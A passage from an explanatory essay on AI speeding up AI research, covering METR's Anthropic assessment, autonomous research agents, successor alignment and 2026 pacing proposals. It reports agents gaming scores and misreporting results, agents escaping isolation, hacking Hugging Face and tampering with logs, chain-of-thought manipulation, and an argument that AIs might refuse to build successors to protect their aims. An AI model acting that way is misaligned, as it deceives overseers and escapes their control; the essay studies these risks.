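METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current increase in the pace of progress, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, according to Brinsa. One researcher told METR that researchers used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Of the eleven researchers the report quotes, dprkay counts two who mention hiring and notes that a third prefers a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic blacked out.

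New training methods could explain part of the speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that reinforcement learning allowed the same research effort to produce larger gains. Anthropic's models may also have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The lower estimate of 1.4 and METR's view that non-AI factors mattered most at the beginning both fit this explanation.

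AI does not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, according to METR's report, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. For now, most of the speed-up comes from AI helping people do research, so step 1 of the scenario remains incomplete even at a company where Claude writes most of the code.

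### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. But outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because most of the reasoning behind it is redacted.

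Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, publicly acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a description of exactly how AI speeds up model training would be valuable to a competitor.

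The assessment was not fully independent of the company either. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions.

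Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which raises a further doubt, because investors might pay more for a company whose products help to improve themselves. However, Anthropic's public figure in August was lower than METR's, and METR said that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic also had a reason to keep the figure low, since a factor of 2 is the threshold in its safety policy.

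Mowshowitz writes that METR's researchers had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates Forethought cites, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the researchers' speed-up.

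Training compute was not growing faster than before, so Cotra assumes that software accounts for the whole speed-up. Forethought assumed that software and compute each normally supply half a year's worth of progress per year. On that assumption, if progress doubles to two years' worth per year, compute still supplies half a year's worth, so software has to supply the other one and a half, three times its usual contribution. If software normally supplies two thirds of progress, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast as usual. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

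Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it.

That would be enough to reach the new speed but not to maintain it. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the company still hires at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift after several months is about 10, but says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

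A tenfold uplift here means that a researcher gets ten days of work done in one, as if everything from reading to typing took a tenth of the time. This differs from adding nine colleagues per researcher, because they would get in each other's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar speed-up. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

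The result is very sensitive to the size of the speed-up. If software normally supplies half of progress and all of the acceleration comes from labour, the method gives these figures before any allowance for the loss of easy improvements:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of software | Labour uplift if labour and compute matter equally | Labour uplift if compute has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
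| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, requires an uplift of about 3, less than the staff's own estimate in March. With the weight that Ho and Whitfill prefer for leading companies, shown in the last column, doubling the pace would require an uplift of 27, more than twice what staff report even in emoji polls. If compute matters as much as Ho and Whitfill think, either the pace has not doubled or much of the increase came from something other than faster researchers.

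### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a different measure, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. It also said it had met its goal of building an AI "research intern". Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

A count of agent-workdays measures how much work people hand over to AI, but not how useful that work is. If each agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much labour as its people provide alone. Under Cotra's assumptions, software would then advance about twice as fast and models would improve about 1.5 times as fast overall. The effect would be smaller if the agents' work were worth less or duplicated others' work. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with a smaller speed-up than METR found at Anthropic, but the two companies measure such different things that the comparison is weak evidence of which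 is ahead.

The gap between OpenAI's two goals resembles the one METR found. An intern can do valuable research under supervision, while an automated researcher would also have to decide what to work on. OpenAI's target for the automated researcher is eighteen months later, which implies that it expects to need people for such decisions until then.

The cost of running the agents may also become a constraint. dprkay reads an OpenAI graph as showing that the researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. If that figure is based on customer prices, OpenAI's own cost might be a tenth as high. Even then, five more doublings would raise the cost to $24,000 a day for each such researcher, unless OpenAI found ways to do the same work with less computation.

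### Why a doubled pace is not self-sustaining

METR's result does not amount to self-sustaining acceleration, partly because outside inputs were still growing. Anthropic was still hiring in 2026, and its training compute was growing, though no faster than before. METR's main analysis also fits a straight line to the scores since October 2025. A steeper line means that models improve at a higher but constant rate, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would make the scores curve upwards.

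There may be some sign that the trend is steepening. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. Data from a few more models would show whether the slope is still rising, but more staff and chips could also cause a rise.

Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound rapidly, since better models would give researchers a larger uplift, which would lead to still better models. In her view, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, a point Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Cotra's own arithmetic also gives reason for caution, because if the uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old pace, a growing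 uplift does not guarantee further acceleration.

The staff's estimates, used here as a rough check, rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in October. At its recent rate, the index would have gained about 17 points in that time, so the estimates grew by just under 7 per cent per point. This is well below the 15 per cent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. The comparison is loose because the internal and public indexes use different points and both estimates come from informal polls. But even these figures, which are probably too high, do not show a self-sustaining loop.

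Davidson separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's report. He thinks it is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, since the models are better at it than he had realised and are improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because that depends on each link in the loop:

- Better models lead to more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before.
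- More labour leads to more total research effort, unless compute for experiments runs short. He has changed his mind only slightly here.
- More effort leads to better models. This link also looks somewhat stronger, because progress from reinforcement learning came more easily than he expected.

The dispute over computing power is about the middle link, and a doubling of progress does rule out some positions in it. With *ρ* at −1 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could make software advance more than twice as fast, yet by Cotra's arithmetic it may have been advancing three times as fast. With *ρ* at −0.5, a threefold pace would take about 42 times the labour, far more than anyone at Anthropic reports. At −0.2 it would take about 12 times, which matches the figure from the Slack polls. But a value of −0.2 still implies a ceiling at 32 times the normal pace, so the speed-up so far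 is also consistent with compute becoming the main constraint later.

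## Experiments in which AI did research on its own

METR's assessment measured people working with AI, but step 1 of the scenario requires AI that does the research by itself. Since 2025, several groups have tested how close AI is to doing this by giving AI agents a problem, some computing power, and hours or days to work alone. An agent is a language model that can run code, read the results and decide what to do next. Agents do best when a computer can score each attempt, and much worse when someone has to judge whether the work was worth doing.

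### Goals that a computer can score

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

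Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training runs will not speed up by anything close to 52 times. The human figure also covers only one working day, and a person might get much further in a week.

A tougher comparison with humans comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents began with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access, so they could not look up the record-holders' methods. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 36 per cent. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally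 new method, and Prime Intellect is not convinced that the tricks that worked would help to train real models.

In a similar contest to train an image classifier, Fable 5 beat the best known training time by 7.6 per cent. But people had to regrade its results, and the post describing the test is titled *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Specification gaming means meeting the wording of a task but not its purpose.

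METR's time horizons show how quickly the length of such tasks has grown. A time horizon is the time a task takes a skilled person, not the time the model spends on it.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | a year later | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | another year later | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

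Anthropic says the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. If that continues, in 2027 models could handle tasks that take a person weeks. The last figure in the table is a minimum because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the model.

Passing automated tests is easier than doing acceptable work. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and checks the model's fix with the software project's own tests. A study in METR's *Notes* found that the people who maintain such projects would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass.

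### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025, applies Good's idea on a small scale. It works on coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The process has five steps:

1. Put one coding agent in an archive.
2. Pick an agent from the archive and have it change its own program, for example by adding a better tool for editing files.
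3. Test the new version on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, another set of programming problems.
4. Use the scores to decide whether the new version joins the archive.
5. Repeat from step 2, starting from any agent in the archive.

The archive branches like a family tree, so a version that scores poorly can still have successful descendants. The loop is recursive because an agent that is better at coding should also be better at changing its own program. Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, reported that it raised the share of SWE-bench problems solved from 20 to 50 per cent.

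Only the program around the language model changed, so the model's own abilities limited what the system could achieve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the process the system used to search for better agents also stayed the same.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a case closer to one model building another, in which GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol's instructions as fairly underspecified, which would mean Sol had to work out much of the method itself. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention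 Sol's contribution. Recursive self-improvement also needs a successor that is better than the model that built it, and Luna is weaker than Sol. In Prime Intellect's contest, Luna closed 26 per cent of the gap, compared with Sol's 36 per cent.

### Open problems with a measurable answer

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents had to invent methods for an unsolved problem. If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to train it with feedback that is sometimes wrong. To imitate this, the study used a small language model to label examples, with many mistakes, and trained a larger model on those labels. It measured how close the larger model could get to the result it would achieve with correct labels.

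The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the small model judges 60 per cent of examples correctly and the larger one would reach 80 per cent with perfect labels. A method that gets the larger model to 70 per cent has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and recovered 97 per cent. The agents used 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

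This comparison is skewed in the agents' favor. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers were also adjusting older methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' code. And the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test.

Some of the agents cheated. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a separate set of coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of using the small model's labels. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

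The agents' best method worked on new kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives scores of 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding. The agents' second-best method scored 75 per cent on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method too crudely.

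Epoch AI compared agents with a stronger human result, a training method called SDPO that researchers had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code, the model gets one score for each attempt, which shows that a program failed but not which line was at fault. SDPO also uses the text of the error messages, which it turns into detailed feedback without another model as a teacher.

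Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 the same starting point and 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. After correcting for this and excluding gains made outside the rules, Epoch AI lowered Sol's figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, effectively no improvement.

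Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory that relied on such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up much of the time saved.

Epoch AI has since tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the task was difficult even for models that had probably seen the idea.

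The gap between the 97 per cent in one study and the 15 per cent in the other is partly due to their different targets. Wen and colleagues' agents had to beat a week of tuning, while Epoch AI's had to match a successful invention. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited what the public version of Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so its result may also understate its ability. But the same public version won Prime Intellect's contest.

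### Papers that researchers judged

Many research questions have no score to measure an agent's success, but the agent can write a paper and people can judge its quality. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. One of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference.

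That workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues note that reviewers saw three of the system's papers and scored one high enough to be accepted, whereas about two of three typical submissions would be accepted. Peer review is also unreliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

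To get better-informed judges, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chip time for experiments.

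The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The reviewers found the opening hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas. But they gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents could consult AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

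GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the second task with different software around it. It used more realistic data but made no new contribution. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, almost 100 hours before the time limit.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the twelve colleagues it surveyed beforehand were more optimistic about the papers, and their typical estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Most were too pessimistic about the engineering.

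Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with Opus 5 and Fable 5. A separate benchmark from November 2026 also requires agents to design their own experiments and choose how to measure success. All five models tested fell short of the target on its 25 research challenges, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). They had only 12 hours, so the result is weaker evidence of what they could do in a week.

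### Research taste

The rejected papers lacked what is often called research taste, the ability to judge whether a question is worth studying, how far to trust a result and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic thinks people are still better at this than AI, and has tried to measure it.

It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. This judge rated suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51 per cent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

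Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which favoured the models in the comparison. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Combining the two sets would give Mythos Preview roughly 42 per cent. The figure would be lower in ordinary work if researchers make good choices more often than bad ones. The improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage, although a judge from the same model family might share the models' preferences.

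Almost all the models in Prime Intellect's contest thought of the same winning ideas, but stronger models were better at interpreting results. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and found that some pairs helped.

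Wen and colleagues question whether taste is necessary, since a large number of varied attempts might find the same answers. Their results partly support this. Even without separate starting directions from people, their agents recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. But these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and did much worse than agents with assigned directions. Trying many ideas also works only when each experiment needs little time and computing power. Testing a wrong guess took these agents less than two hours of training on a small model, whereas a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could test few ideas at full scale.

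Anthropic argues that taste in choosing research directions may matter less than people think, because breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If choosing directions is only a few per cent of the work, people can do that and leave the rest to AI. This is a good argument for faster research but a weaker one for research without people, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do nearly all the work by volume and both papers still failed.

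### Why only narrow capabilities might accelerate

These results are the main reason to separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. The narrow ones, according to Cunningham and colleagues, include much of mathematics and coding, as well as making algorithms more efficient. AI progress could keep accelerating in these areas while broad capabilities improved at a steady or falling rate.

Their condition for acceleration in algorithms was *d* + (*a* × *b*) > 1, where *a* and *b* now refer to narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, a stricter condition has to hold:

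*d* + (*a* × *b*) + *s* > 1

The new term, *s*, describes how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. It is zero if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency always raises broad capabilities by the same percentage, and negative if that percentage shrinks.

Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and *s* is −0.3, so the total is 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, algorithmic progress becomes about 15 per cent faster, but growth in broad capabilities becomes about 7 per cent slower. The laboratory would see progress speed up, while a hospital using its models would see it slow down.

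Cunningham and colleagues think *s* could be negative if broad skills run short of data. A model can practise speeding up code millions of times because a timer can grade every attempt, but there is no comparable supply of graded attempts for running a hospital ward. Within AI research, they likewise expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where a fair test requires expensive training.

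AI's mathematical results in 2026 show how far it can go when its work is easy to check. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready a day after the models found the proof. Earlier in the year, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

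These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than tune what people have already invented. However, mathematicians had chosen the problems long before and knew exactly what would count as a solution, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would make a convincing answer.

A score alone is not enough either, since Epoch AI's agents had one and still failed. Each attempt required a costly training run, and luck could change the result, whereas a proof checker can definitively determine at almost no cost whether a proof is correct. Much of AI research is more like the agents' task than like checking proofs.

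Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average against the standards for human work. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two newer models, then at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, still did not meet its standard for an employee.

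### How narrow gains could spread

Progress on narrow tasks would spread more easily to other tasks if AI learned to judge work that a computer cannot score. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly for this reason. A method that gets good performance from imperfect feedback could train models on less clearly defined tasks, such as deciding what a research project should cover. People's judgements of such projects are often wrong or inconsistent, but they would only need to contain some useful information for the method to work. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' methods work on such tasks.

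Research taste might also improve as models do, without any special method. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models at first could not do and later learned. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another Claude judged success, and people still supplied the goals.

Kirgis and colleagues think the AI reviewers that their agents consulted could offer another route. If models can recognise good research more reliably than they produce it, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as a score for reinforcement learning. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it was too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright, and one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting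 early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the experiment also couldn't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

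## Whether successors would keep their aims, and the 2026 proposals to slow down

If AI takes over AI research, it will also set the aims of each new model. People would have trained only the first few models, but the last ones would run the farms and clinics in the second half of the scenario. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile would therefore have to hold for every later machine too. If one generation stopped serving people, its successors would probably have the same fault, and people could no longer decide who got the output, however much there was.

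So far people have supervised every hand-over from one model to the next, but they do less of the work each month. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. They warn that people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix faults.

### The odds over 20 hand-overs

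Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes 20 hand-overs, and that each one preserves the aims with a probability of 99 per cent, regardless of what happens at the others. The probability that all 20 succeed is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

so there is an 18 per cent chance of losing the aims somewhere along the way. To make the whole chain 99 per cent safe, each hand-over would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time, which means failing once in 2,000.

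The 99 per cent is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one. The assumption that the hand-overs are independent matters just as much:

| Assumption | Chance that all 20 hand-overs preserve the aims |
|---|---|
| Each has a separate 1 per cent risk | 82% |
| As above, but people catch and undo half of the failures | 90% |
| The training method has a 1 per cent chance of a basic flaw, and otherwise always works | 99% |
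| The risk starts at 1 per cent and doubles after every five hand-overs | 46% |

Assuming that failures are independent may be too pessimistic, because they can share a cause. A method that has worked several times will probably work again, and people who notice a failure can go back to an earlier model.

It may also be too optimistic, because each generation is likely to be harder for people to check than the one before, so the risk could rise. Chan and colleagues add that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, in which case a single failure might be impossible to undo. Aims could also drift by amounts too small for any test to detect, so that every handover looked successful.

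Existing safeguards give little reason to think that a failure rate of one in 2,000 is close. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on tests of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In October, Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

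### Trusting a smarter successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a formal version of the problem in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. An AI that wants its successor to share its goal can't check all the successor's decisions in advance, because an AI able to work them all out would already be as smart as the successor. Similarly, a mediocre chess player who writes a strong chess program can't predict its moves but may still have good reason to expect it to win.

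Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagined an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. To approve a successor built on the same principle, it would reason like this:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

The argument breaks down at the second step. If both AIs use the same system of logic, the first has to prove that everything provable in its own system is true, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Let □*P* mean that the system can prove the statement *P*. Löb showed that if the system can prove

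□*P* → *P*

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself. A system that could prove this for every statement, including 0 = 1, could therefore prove that 0 = 1, and then anything at all, so its proofs would be worthless.

An AI can still approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation can then prove less than the last, so an AI that starts with 20 levels of logic to spare has none left after 20 hand-overs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found several partial ways around this, all with drawbacks. Later, in 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed that an idealised reasoner using probabilities instead of proofs can come to trust its own future beliefs.

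Today's models don't prove theorems before they act, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from building successors. But their developers also have no proof of how a new model will behave. They test it in a sample of situations, and it may behave differently in others, especially if it can tell when it is being tested.

Even a perfect proof would only ensure that the successor had the same aims as its predecessor. If the first generation's aims were slightly wrong, perfect proofs at every step would pass the mistake on to all later generations. People would therefore want each generation to accept correction, which is different from keeping its aims fixed.

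### Why an AI might refuse to build its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that this difficulty might prevent an intelligence explosion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he points out that an AI with goals has a reason to protect them. A more capable successor with different goals would pursue those instead, and could push its predecessor aside. An AI that did not know how to align its successor would face the same danger that people face from AI today, so it might decline to build one. Anthropic's June essay similarly suggests that models which cannot solve alignment might be wise enough to halt development.

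This would be a convenient brake, because it would work best on the AIs that best understood the danger. But it requires an AI that cares what happens after it is replaced. Current models show little sign of caring, and GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained another model when OpenAI gave it the job. An AI might also build a successor because it expected a rival to build something stronger anyway, which is why companies go ahead now.

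In Salib's argument, an AI would hold back from building successors to protect its own aims, which are not necessarily people's. If it learned how to align successors with itself, it would have no further reason to hold back, and it could reliably pass on any faults in its aims.

### Using AI to align AI

The optimistic reply is that AI able to do AI research can also do alignment research. Developers would then only have to align each model well enough for it to help align the next, and each of these steps is much smaller than working out today how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher.

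The weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence so far, although the method they tried on a full-size model produced no clear gain. Alignment research may also be harder to automate than other AI research, because no test can yet show that a model will keep serving people in new situations. If AI speeds up easily checked work more than work that is hard to check, capabilities could get further ahead of alignment even while both improve.

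One of the main ways developers check models for misbehaviour is by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that this method is already becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and they can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

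Pachocki nevertheless thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, because it responds to the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. The argument is not entirely circular, since a model could help defend against systems weaker than itself, but people would need to be able to trust that model.

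OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned models and cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Pachocki says that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### What the 2026 proposals would slow down

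On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

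The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, and left open when to use it. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pacing" as control over when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability.

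Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that autumn. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements:

- Companies assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
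- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- Government can control the pace at the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

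Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei says the company may lengthen it. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and says this freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Burtsev's reproduction number gives a rough idea of what different waits would do. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 further ones, a development cycle takes three months, and the wait adds to the length of every cycle:

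| Wait at each hand-over | Growth of an improvement's effect in a year | Time added over 20 hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 times | none |
| 14 days | 4.1 times | 9 months |
| 60 days | 2.7 times | 3.3 years |
| 90 days | 2.3 times | 4.9 years |

The reproduction number stays above 1 in every row, so a waiting period would slow an explosion but not prevent one. The delay would be shorter than in the table if the older model kept doing research during the wait. The main benefit would be time for people to examine each new model before it could influence its successor. This would improve the odds over 20 hand-overs only if they could find the faults in that time.

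In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

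The proposal addresses a danger that would remain even if every successor kept its predecessor's aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's view that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A limit would stop AI partway to superintelligence, but the need for human work could still end.

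### How anyone would check

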